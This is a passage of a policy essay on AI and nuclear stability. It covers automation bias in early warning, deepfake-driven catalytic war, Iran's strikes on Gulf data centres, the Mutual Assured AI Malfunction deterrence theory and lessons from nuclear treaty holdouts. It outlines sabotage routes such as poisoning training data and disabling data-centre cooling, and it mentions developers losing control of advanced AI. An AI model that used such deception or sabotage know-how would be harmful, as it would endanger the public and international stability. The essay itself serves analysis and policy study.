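This makes a fully automatic launch unlikely, but a government can keep the final decision and still let computers influence it. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a computer program called VRYAN, which compared American and Soviet strength. Soviet leaders were supposed to use it to judge when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues write that intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted what the leaders already feared. The program turned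 these reports into alarming numbers, which made the leaders more afraid, and the officers then collected more reports of the same kind. Many leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them trust the numbers more.

The program had no connection to any missile, but it raised the leaders' estimate of the chance of attack, and the decision in the earlier inequality depends on that estimate. A modern language model could write a far more persuasive assessment from equally biased reports. North Korean officials have even less freedom to contradict their leader than Soviet officials had, so a downloaded model that summarised their reports for Kim could give him a fluent restatement of his own fears.

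Better AI can't easily solve this problem, because nobody has data on preparations for a nuclear first strike. Horowitz and colleagues note that a model could flag unusual behaviour but would have no real examples from which to learn what it meant. Years of correct reports in peacetime would be weak evidence of how the system would perform in a crisis, though they might well convince its users that it was reliable.

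### What Petrov did, and why people trust machines

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The warning was false, caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds, but the computer gave it the highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later put the odds that the attack was real at 50–50. His crew found no fault in the equipment but could not see any missiles in the satellite's pictures, and Petrov reported a false alarm.

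Podvig calls the danger of nuclear war during Petrov's false alarm "somewhat exaggerated", though many people believe Petrov prevented one. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers had received others before and would probably have recognised this one as false. Even if they had acted on it, the leaders would probably have issued at most the preliminary command, after which the procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions. This is a good argument against the popular belief, but it also shows how much protection came from human judgement and the wait for explosions, which a launch-on-warning machine would remove.

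Petrov also doubted the alarm because the system was new and known to make mistakes, and because a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. Other Soviet officers were similarly sceptical. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and the rest recognised the mistake. If computers had carried out the order, presumably all of them would have gone on alert.

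People are less sceptical of machines that usually work. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement over other evidence, including their own judgement. In flight simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe, people with a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it failed to report and followed its advice even when their training suggested it was wrong. In 2003 American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. A human had the final decision each time, but army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

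A more accurate warning system can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose an old system gives ten false alarms a year and officers believe one in 10,000, so the yearly chance of a serious mistake is 0.1%. If a new AI system gives only one false alarm a year but officers trust it more and believe one in 100, the chance rises to 1%. If training kept the officers as sceptical as before, the chance would fall to 0.01%.

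Better design can also reduce the risk from false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Petrov's screen could have shown what the satellite had detected, a flash, and left him to interpret it. AI might also spot false signals that humans miss, or keep communications working in a crisis so that a leader could wait. But a government that could lose its whole arsenal in one attack will worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and will probably tune its system accordingly. Horowitz and colleagues describe this worry among Chinese officials, and North Korea has much more reason for it. An enemy who understood the system might also try to set it off.

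### Who has promised to keep humans in control

The United States, Britain, France and China have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. Russia has not, as Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Delegating Destruction*, and North Korea has made no known pledge. So the promises come mostly from governments with relatively secure arsenals, which the inequality suggests had the least reason to automate launch decisions.

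The pledges also differ in what they cover. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That would cover some of the problems with automated warnings and advice. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not limit how much of the advice behind that decision can come from a machine.

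Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Involvement is also a looser standard than control, since people can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as the Patriot crews were.

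Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear powers to sign a binding ban on automated launch and write it into their own laws. They admit that checking compliance would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible, since inspectors would have to examine a country's most secret software. A ban might still discourage governments from automating launch for blackmail. A system built to frighten an enemy is useless unless its owner announces it, and a government that had signed the ban could not announce it without admitting that it had broken its word. The ban would do much less to stop a frightened government from building a system in secret to reassure itself.

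## Whether a third state could use AI deception to start a nuclear war

A government that leaves every launch decision to humans can still launch by mistake if somebody gives its leaders false evidence. Another state might deliberately supply that evidence. Convincing fake video is now very cheap to make, so even a state without nuclear weapons, such as Iran, might conceivably start a nuclear war between two states that have them.

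### The Cold War idea of catalytic war

Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two states that a third party sets off. In the early 1960s, American strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and then sit it out. Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962) was devoted to the idea. In *Some Problems in the Near Future* (1962), Kahn asked how a country should react if missiles from an unknown submarine destroyed two of its cities. If several countries had such submarines, nobody could tell whose it was. If one country was the obvious suspect, a different country could attack more safely, because the suspect would get the blame.

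Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that a third party might now be able to start a nuclear war with false evidence of an attack, which is much easier to get than the real nuclear missiles Kahn's attacker needed.

Political scientists also use the word "catalytic" for a different strategy, in which a state uses a small nuclear arsenal to make a powerful patron intervene on its behalf. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2015) lists South Africa, Israel and Pakistan as countries that began this way. According to *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010), Pakistan changed its strategy in 1998. But when its army chief, Asim Munir, made nuclear threats in August 2025, the Observer Research Foundation saw them as an attempt to draw in the United States. A state with this strategy has to make its threats openly so that its patron will respond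 and stop a war, whereas a state plotting a catalytic war has to hide its part in getting others to fight.

### Who would want one

Very few governments would want to start a nuclear war between other countries. Péczeli, in *How do non-state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict*, notes that many scholars doubted such a plot was plausible even during the Cold War, because the plotter could expect serious retaliation if discovered. The war would also hurt the plotter. A nuclear war between the United States and China would ruin North Korea's main trading partner and might well spread to the Korean peninsula, and Russia could not be confident of staying out of it. The most likely exceptions are a leader who expects to die anyway and a group that wants chaos.

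Governments have many more reasons to try a smaller deception than to start a nuclear war deliberately. Iran might fake signs of a Chinese move against Taiwan so that American ships leave the Gulf, or Russia might fake a crisis in Asia to distract Washington from Ukraine. Neither would want a war, but neither could control how the United States reacted. If the United States puts forces on alert because of a fake, China may respond to that real alert with one of its own. Exposing the fake would then not be enough to end the danger, because each side would have real evidence that the other was preparing to fight. A limited deception that escalates unintentionally therefore seems a more likely cause of a catalytic war than a deliberate plot.

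### Five links that all have to hold

For a deception to lead to a nuclear launch, somebody must make convincing false material, and that material must reach the people who decide, pass their checks, fit what they already fear, and change an order before anyone exposes it.

AI has helped deceivers most with making fake material. Byman, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any actor in a conflict could now generate realistic audio, video and text of its opponent's leaders. Herbert Lin of Stanford University adds in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that language models take so little expertise to use that many more people can attempt this kind of deception. Satellite images can be faked too. According to Coda Story, scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons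 laboratory, made satellite images showing vegetation that did not exist, and missile launchers could in theory be faked the same way.

The material then has to reach decision makers. A forger could break into a warning network and insert false data, but Péczeli considers this very difficult because the networks are heavily protected and have many backups. It's easier to publish a fake and wait for officials to find it, and a president with a phone may see it before any analyst does. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) explains that when American warning systems detect a threat, officials look for confirmation in secret and public sources, including social media and foreign news.

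In passages quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin warns that AI can flood analysts with plausible false leads, each of which they have to treat as possibly real. That volume makes checking harder. The best protection is a sensor the forger can't reach. A fake video of a general announcing a launch can't make a missile appear on radar. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars later track the missile, so somebody faking an attack would have to fool both.

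Preparations for an attack are easier to fake than an attack itself. Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a third party flooding public mapping sites with false images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move. In his scenario, a rival that can't confirm or dismiss the images strikes first. Radar wouldn't help the rival check them, because no missile has been launched, and a satellite able to photograph the real launchers might not pass over for hours.

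Whether leaders believe a fake also depends on their existing beliefs, which research cited by Johnson suggests matter more than gullibility. The research also suggests that people may accept a fake that is easy to debunk. A forger can use AI to tailor a fake to each audience's fears. A crisis would also make a fake more believable. Podvig told Coda Story that when an erroneous preliminary launch command once went out in Russia, all but one of the division command posts dismissed it because they expected a real attack to follow a period of rising tension. During a crisis, they would not have had that reason to doubt the command.

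Finally, for the deception to start a war, leaders would have to act before the truth comes out. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that they may have only minutes to decide if they plan to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. AI does little to change a missile's flight time, though a forger could use it to answer each denial with new fakes. A country that can retaliate after being hit can wait, so Dumbacher argues that the United States should put accuracy before speed.

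A hotline lets a government ask its rival directly. Dumbacher writes that the United States has one with Russia but not with China, though the American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

### How much one strong check is worth

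The chance that a single fake leads to a nuclear launch is the product of the chances at the five links, each calculated assuming the earlier links have held. The numbers here are invented.

| Link | In calm times | In a crisis | In a crisis, with a strong check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a convincing fake | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| It reaches decision makers | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| It survives checking | 5% | 20% | 2% |
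| It fits what they fear | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| It changes a launch order in time | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| All five | About 1 in 1.1 million | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 11,000 |

The crisis makes a launch a thousand times as likely, although no single step towards it becomes more than 20 times as likely. The strong check then cuts the probability of a launch by 90%, even if nobody stops the forgers, educates the public or calms the leaders.

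Better forgery alone would add little, because raising the chance of making a convincing fake from 90% to 100% would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. AI would add much more if its fakes also survived checking more often, or if it let a forger try many times. Fifty separate fakes in the same crisis, each with a 1 in 1,100 chance of success, would together have about a 4.4% chance if the attempts were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because analysts who had already caught ten fakes would be suspicious of the eleventh.

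Checks have to be independent too. Two checks that each miss 20% of fakes will together miss only 4% if they use unrelated evidence, but still 20% if both rely on the same false report. An internet search can easily fail in this way. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, found that the first result of a search for nuclear weapons in Romania was a false story that the United States had moved some there from Turkey, and the denials were further down.

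Lin's three scenarios all belong in the crisis columns: a conflict over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), a summary of Lin's article, describes AI distorting what leaders perceive, contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals that nuclear powers send one another. The Korean scenario has the weakest checks, since North Korea has no known early-warning satellites and strongly fears a surprise attack. It would probably be easier to deceive than the United States.

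### Pakistan's warning to Israel in 2016

On 23 December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan "is a Nuclear state too". He was responding to a story on the website AWD News which, RFE/RL reported, quoted Moshe Ya'alon as threatening to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. Israel's defence ministry said the next day that the story was entirely false. Asif could easily have spotted that it was fake because, as NDTV noted, it named Ya'alon as Israel's defence minister, a post he had resigned in May.

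Pakistan's defence minister, Asif, believed the fake story, but it did not lead to any order to nuclear forces. There is no public sign that Pakistan moved any of those forces, and The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* describes other officials criticising Asif. The story was ordinary text that anybody could have typed, so the case doesn't show what AI adds.

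It may, however, be a rare real example of a third state's deception. The Express Tribune reported that Lee Foster, an analyst at the security company FireEye, later linked AWD News to an Iranian influence operation. If Foster was right, a fake story from an Iranian operation led Pakistan to make a nuclear threat against Israel. Iran may not have wanted that threat, since a plan to make Israel look bad to Pakistanis would explain the story just as well. In that case, the deception was limited and its makers may not have foreseen its effect.

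### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims in 2022

On 23 October 2022, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had nearly finished building a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts that day to repeat the claim. At the time, about 25,000 Russian soldiers were at risk of being trapped on the west bank of the Dnipro river.

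CSIS's *Six Days in October* recounts how the United States, Britain and France quickly called the claim transparently false. Russia's top general made more calls on 24 October, and two days later Vladimir Putin repeated the claim and oversaw a nuclear exercise. The urgent warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October, and Western officials never learned for certain why Russia had issued them. They feared that Russia wanted a pretext to use a nuclear weapon, and Joe Biden said during the crisis that he did not know whether Russia was planning to stage an attack and blame Ukraine.

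Analysts still disagree about the campaign's purpose. Clark (2022), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, thought Moscow probably wanted to press Ukraine into concessions and intimidate NATO. Polina Sinovets, whose account Drollette summarises, also thinks Russia meant to intimidate, in order to protect its withdrawal. CSIS finds this explanation comparatively weak because the claims came with no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movement of Russian nuclear forces. It thinks the evidence better fits preparation for nuclear use, or a sincere Russian belief that Ukraine had such a bomb, which would make the campaign a dangerous mistake rather than a deception.

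Russia's evidence for its "dirty bomb" claims was poor. Bunn (2022) debunked them in detail in *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated*, and EA WorldView reported that the first slide of a Russian military briefing used an old picture from Syria. IAEA inspectors visited the Ukrainian sites and found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. According to Drollette, Sinovets says that Russia also used deepfakes. But a recycled picture and some telephone calls were enough to alarm several governments.

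The United States kept the danger down by relying almost entirely on statements and private diplomacy, and by encouraging India and China to speak out against nuclear use. It did not fly bombers to show resolve, which Russia might have taken as proof that an attack was coming.

### Fabricated media in the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, when convincing AI fakes were already easy to make. The most widely reported fake of the conflict was a video in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news outlets repeated it. A false report of lost aircraft is unlikely to start a nuclear war, but a forger could as easily have made Chaudhry appear to announce a nuclear alert.

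Even the real news was confusing. On 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Asif, who was defence minister again, then said there had been no such meeting. People would have had some reason to believe a fake nuclear alert published that day.

No public evidence shows that the fakes reached either country's nuclear commanders or changed an order, and the fighting stopped that afternoon after the two armies spoke by hotline. There is also no public evidence that a third state made the fakes, and supporters of both sides had plenty of reason to make them. The episode shows that somebody will now fake statements by senior officers during a war between nuclear powers, and that news organisations may repeat them. It is weaker evidence about whether commanders would believe them, because the fighting lasted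 only four days and neither government has published what its commanders saw.

### Whether leaders would trust what they see

Dumbacher worries most that AI deception could fool one person for a few minutes at the wrong time. An American president can legally order a nuclear launch without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. A president who had just watched a convincing fake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. Dumbacher suggests requiring the president to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike, or setting aside time for intelligence staff to validate the evidence. She would also keep AI out of early warning, because a system that falsely reported an attack would put officers in Petrov's position, and they might trust it more than he trusted his system.

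Sceptics answer that leaders and their staffs don't treat a video from the internet as evidence of an attack. *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) proposes better institutions, rather than detection software, as the backstop against fakes. Podvig told Coda Story that the Russian military has a culture of scepticism about fancy technology. The war in Ukraine offers the sceptics some support. A deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms spread widely in March 2022, but he quickly denied it and the army kept fighting.

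The sceptics are probably right about most fakes. But institutions can protect a country only if its leaders wait to hear from them, and Asif did not. So the most useful of Dumbacher's proposals are those that would force a president to wait.

Distrust would make leaders harder to trick into a war, but it would also make them harder to reassure. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations, warned in Coda Story that officials may come to doubt good data because they assume an enemy would fake it. In a crisis, that could lead them to dismiss a rival's genuine assurance that no attack was under way.

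### When the deceiver is a party to the crisis

A state already in a crisis has better ways to deceive than an outsider does. It can move real troops or missiles to support a false story, so independent sensors will confirm part of it. It can also use official channels, which other governments can't ignore. Kahn described a large power secretly staging a missile launch by a small power to justify disarming it. Russia's 2022 claims would have served a similar purpose if Russia was looking for a pretext.

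An outsider has to impersonate someone else and stay hidden, but it may be able to deceive both sides at once, which Johnson calls a double-sided catalytic attack. Each government sees false evidence of an attack by the other, and each truthfully denies attacking.

If a third state has fooled two governments that don't want war, they can use a hotline to compare evidence and may discover that neither attacked. A hotline is less useful when one of the two governments is behind the deception, because a secure line can prove who is speaking but not that the speaker is telling the truth. In 2022, for example, Shoigu used telephone calls between defence ministers to spread the dirty bomb story.

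A third state would therefore be most likely to succeed against two governments that rarely talk. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine hotline calls in April 2023. If someone faked an order for a strike on Kim Jong Un, Seoul might know within minutes that it was false and still be unable to tell him.

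## Attacks on data centres and other ways to disrupt the leaders

A state can also affect the leaders in AI without deceiving anybody, by destroying their data centres. Iran attacked several data centres in 2026, first with drones and later with cruise missiles, and needed no advanced AI of its own to do so.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after the war with the United States and Israel began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, the journalist Kahn (2026) reported failures in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

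Iran may not have meant to hit all three. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defence think tank, calls the Emirati hits very probably deliberate, because the drones can easily find a building that large and Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely. It attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain hit was also deliberate, to find out how such centres helped the enemy's armed forces. I'd give more weight to RUSI's account, because a government at war has good reason to claim that it planned an accidental hit.

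The American military uses Amazon's cloud, partly to run Anthropic's Claude for intelligence work. But nobody has shown that the damaged buildings held any military data, and RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly didn't know whether they did. Two other motives seem at least as likely: frightening investors away from the Gulf, and making the war felt in ordinary life.

Iran then widened the threat. In March the news agency Tasnim, which is close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of 29 technology sites in the region belonging to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list followed the bombing of a bank in Tehran, according to Ynet's *After Amazon data center strike, Iran threatens Google, Microsoft and Nvidia*. At the end of the month the Guards named 18 companies and accused them of helping to plan American strikes. The Emirati AI company G42 seems to have been the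 only one from outside the United States, according to the trade magazine Capacity (2026).

On 21 July Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain data centre again. The Guards said this was a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) reports that they also called the data centre the "digital eye" of the American military command for the region. Three days later they claimed to have destroyed what was left of it. In *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Goldman (2026) counts at least five data centres that the two sides had attacked by August. The United States attacked one of these, in Iran, in response to Iran's strikes.

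The damage has lasted. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on 15 September Amazon announced it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

### Cloud services and frontier development

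There is no public sign that any of this interrupted the training of a frontier model. Amazon's Gulf sites mainly served businesses and governments in the region, and nearly all frontier training takes place elsewhere. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, between the two attacks on Bahrain.

The effect on the Gulf's own AI plans is harder to judge. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that the strikes had failed, because the region still had patient state investors, cheap energy and a good position for serving South Asia and East Africa. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were together planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity. (Analysts often measure data centres by the electricity they can use.)

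By September the UAE was changing the largest of these projects, a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. Sources told Reuters they expected the government to spread most of it across the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and sites inside mountains. In April Iran had published a video that threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, and showed a map of its supposed location. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

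Later events mostly support Soliman. In late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start up this year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In November, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI had signed several more agreements there. So the war has probably made Gulf data centres more expensive, more scattered and harder to insure, without stopping them.

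Even a successful attack on Stargate UAE would cost the leaders little compared with what they already spend. The full gigawatt costs $30 billion, so the first 200 megawatts should cost about $6 billion. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion this year, or about $6 billion every ten days. Replacing the chips might take much longer, since every developer is already short of them.

Soliman thinks the Gulf can defend its data centres, because only 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran had launched by 6 May got through, or 4.9%. That rate is less reassuring for a large building that can't move. If each drone has an independent 4.9% chance of arriving, an attacker would need to launch 47 for a 90% chance that at least one does. Iran launched more than a hundred times that many. One drone won't destroy a campus, but Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that destroying some of the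 cooling units can take a data centre offline.

### Could it happen in the United States?

Iranian drones launched from Iran can't reach data centres in Virginia or Texas. Russian and North Korean missiles can, but North Korea's long-range missiles are designed to carry nuclear warheads, and many of Russia's can carry them too. American officers who saw one coming would have no way to know that it was aimed at a data centre.

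An attack by people on the ground is more plausible. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in lorries and used them to damage bombers at their bases. In 2024 men working for Russia's Wagner Group set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. A data centre's power lines and cooling equipment usually stand in the open, and large transformers can take years to replace.

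America's computing power is spread over many sites. Ukraine's drones could put a noticeable part of Russia's capacity out of service in October because Russia has so little. Doing the same to the United States would take a campaign that Washington would treat as war. A smaller attack could still delay a particular model if the developer was training it at one or two sites.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

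Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A country racing to build superintelligence could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain a power that may let it dominate every rival. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

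They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

- spying on the developer
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would usually be enough, and that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China. To keep that position stable, they want governments to make the ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, allow some inspection and agree not to fortify the largest sites.

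The Gulf's reaction to Iran already conflicts with that last proposal. A shelter that protects computers from Iranian drones would also help protect a bid for dominance from Chinese sabotage, and Beijing can't easily tell from outside which purpose the builders intended.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of IAPS, an American think tank, breaks the theory into three premises. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence; if so, a 60% chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months; and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25%.

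Delaney has several doubts about the premises. AI improves gradually, so no obvious event marks the time for China to act, and the United States could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. China may also think it can catch up, or fear retaliation. But a vague threat can still deter, and a few small acts of sabotage might show Washington where China's limits are.

### Adding Russia and North Korea

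Hendrycks and colleagues consider rogue states mainly as buyers of AI chips, and warn that MAIM works less well if such states acquire many of them. But sabotage doesn't require AI chips. Russia and North Korea could already threaten American projects with hackers and agents, and Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to do so because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

More potential saboteurs would mean more chances for a needless attack. Suppose each state has a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that an American project is about to make it helpless, and attacks whenever it thinks so. With three such states, the chance of at least one needless attack is about 14% a year, if their mistakes are independent. To avoid an attack, an American developer would also have to stay within what the most nervous government would tolerate, and might not know which government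 that was.

Russia and North Korea probably also know less than China about what American developers are doing. China has many more people working on AI, and its own frontier companies help it interpret what its spies collect. Russia has excellent hackers but fewer experts who can interpret what they steal, and North Korea has fewer still. Either country might miss a real bid for dominance or panic over a company's boast. Inspections could help, and Russia and the United States have long experience of inspecting each other's nuclear weapons, but it's hard to imagine an American company admitting North Korean inspectors.

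It would also be harder to know whom to blame. If a training run failed mysteriously, Washington might suspect China when Russia was responsible. Herman Kahn described the same problem with a missile fired from an unknown submarine, but corrupted training data leaves less evidence than a missile. MAIM relies on states using sabotage to send a clear message, and the message isn't clear if the target can't tell which of three states sent it.

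Nuclear weapons would give the saboteur some protection from retaliation. The United States bombed Iran repeatedly this year, but would hesitate to bomb nuclear-armed Russia or North Korea over a burnt-out transformer. When neither side dares to start a nuclear war, smaller attacks can become safer, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. The protection is strongest for attacks that a government can deny, and it weakens as the damage grows. Delaney's ladder for China includes nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics over a wide area and set AI back by years. North Korea might need only a few warheads to do this, but it would be an obvious nuclear attack, and Kim Jong Un could not expect to survive the retaliation.

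I think the third premise is weakened most when the saboteur is Russia or North Korea rather than China. China could offer to slow its own AI if the United States slowed too, which would give an American president a respectable reason to agree. Russia and North Korea have no frontier projects to stop, so they could only offer to end the sabotage, and a president who accepted would look as if he had given in to blackmail.

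### Would a state strike before AI could disarm it?

Russia's strongest motive for sabotage would be fear for its nuclear deterrent. Such sabotage would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects to be weaker later, even though nobody is about to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but none of the three countries attacked could retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

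A government that thinks only of its own losses should attack if

fall in the chance of being disarmed × loss from being disarmed > chance that the attack causes nuclear war × loss from nuclear war

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russian leaders see a 30% chance that American AI will disarm them, and think sabotage would cut it to 15%. If they consider being disarmed a third as bad as nuclear war, they should accept up to a 5% risk of starting one. A covert cyberattack with a 0.5% risk would then be worthwhile, but missile strikes on American data centres with a 30% risk would not. If the leaders instead felt certain of being disarmed and thought it as bad as nuclear war, halving the danger would justify a risk of up to 50%, so the missile strikes would also seem worthwhile.

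I doubt that Russian leaders will ever be that certain. Delaney points out that command systems can run without an outside connection, and that even a superintelligent attacker might leave dozens of warheads usable. Russia could also respond by building more missiles or hiding them better. And since AI improves gradually, there may never be a point when waiting longer is obviously fatal. North Korea has fewer warheads and less room for error, but an early strike would bring on the destruction it feared. The argument therefore gives much more reason to expect espionage and covert sabotage than an early nuclear attack, except perhaps in a crisis that has already turned violent.

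### Slower development or a more dangerous race

Sabotage could in principle make the world safer by giving researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. Suppose a six-month delay cuts the chance of losing control from 10% to 9%. If loss of control and nuclear war are equally bad, sabotage is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than one percentage point. Delaney observes that people who think control is almost impossible without a long pause should accept more risk of war than people who don't.

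But Russia, Iran or North Korea probably couldn't impose a long pause. Months of war in the Gulf destroyed data and buildings without visibly slowing frontier AI development. An attack that did slow American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue, and the US government might respond by rushing its developers and cutting their safety tests. Covert sabotage adds another danger, because corrupting a model's training data may weaken the model or make it behave in ways its developer doesn't understand.

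Attacks also encourage secrecy. The site of Stargate UAE was not publicly known until Iran published its map, and people familiar with the project told Reuters the location was right. The next developer will presumably hide its plans better and build more of its facilities underground. Rivals would then have to rely more on rumour when deciding whether to attack, and inspectors would find it harder to check any agreed limit on training.

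Disruption by these three states therefore seems more likely to raise the risk of catastrophe than to lower it. The delays would probably be short and mainly affect one side, while the resulting fear and secrecy could last for years.

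## What North Korea and Iran teach about holdouts from an AI agreement

Any agreed limit on AI training would also have to cope with holdouts, meaning states that refuse to join, join and then leave, or cheat as members. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has had all three kinds. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. North Korea joined and left. Iran has stayed in, but other members accuse it of violating its obligations.

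There were five recognised nuclear powers when the nuclear treaty took effect, and probably only three more countries have got the bomb in the 56 years since. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, puts the number at four and counts this record against an AI treaty. But the fourth country is Israel, which is commonly believed to have had weapons before anyone signed the treaty, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Of the three newcomers, only North Korea had ever been a member of the treaty, and no other state has used the treaty's exit clause.

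### How North Korea got out

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 the IAEA, which had intelligence from member governments, demanded a special inspection of two more sites. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

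In 1994 North Korea unloaded spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul in return. The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped work on two larger reactors. In exchange, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

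The freeze lasted eight years. North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But it also worked secretly on enriching uranium, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see, and the promised power reactors fell years behind schedule. American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it left the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

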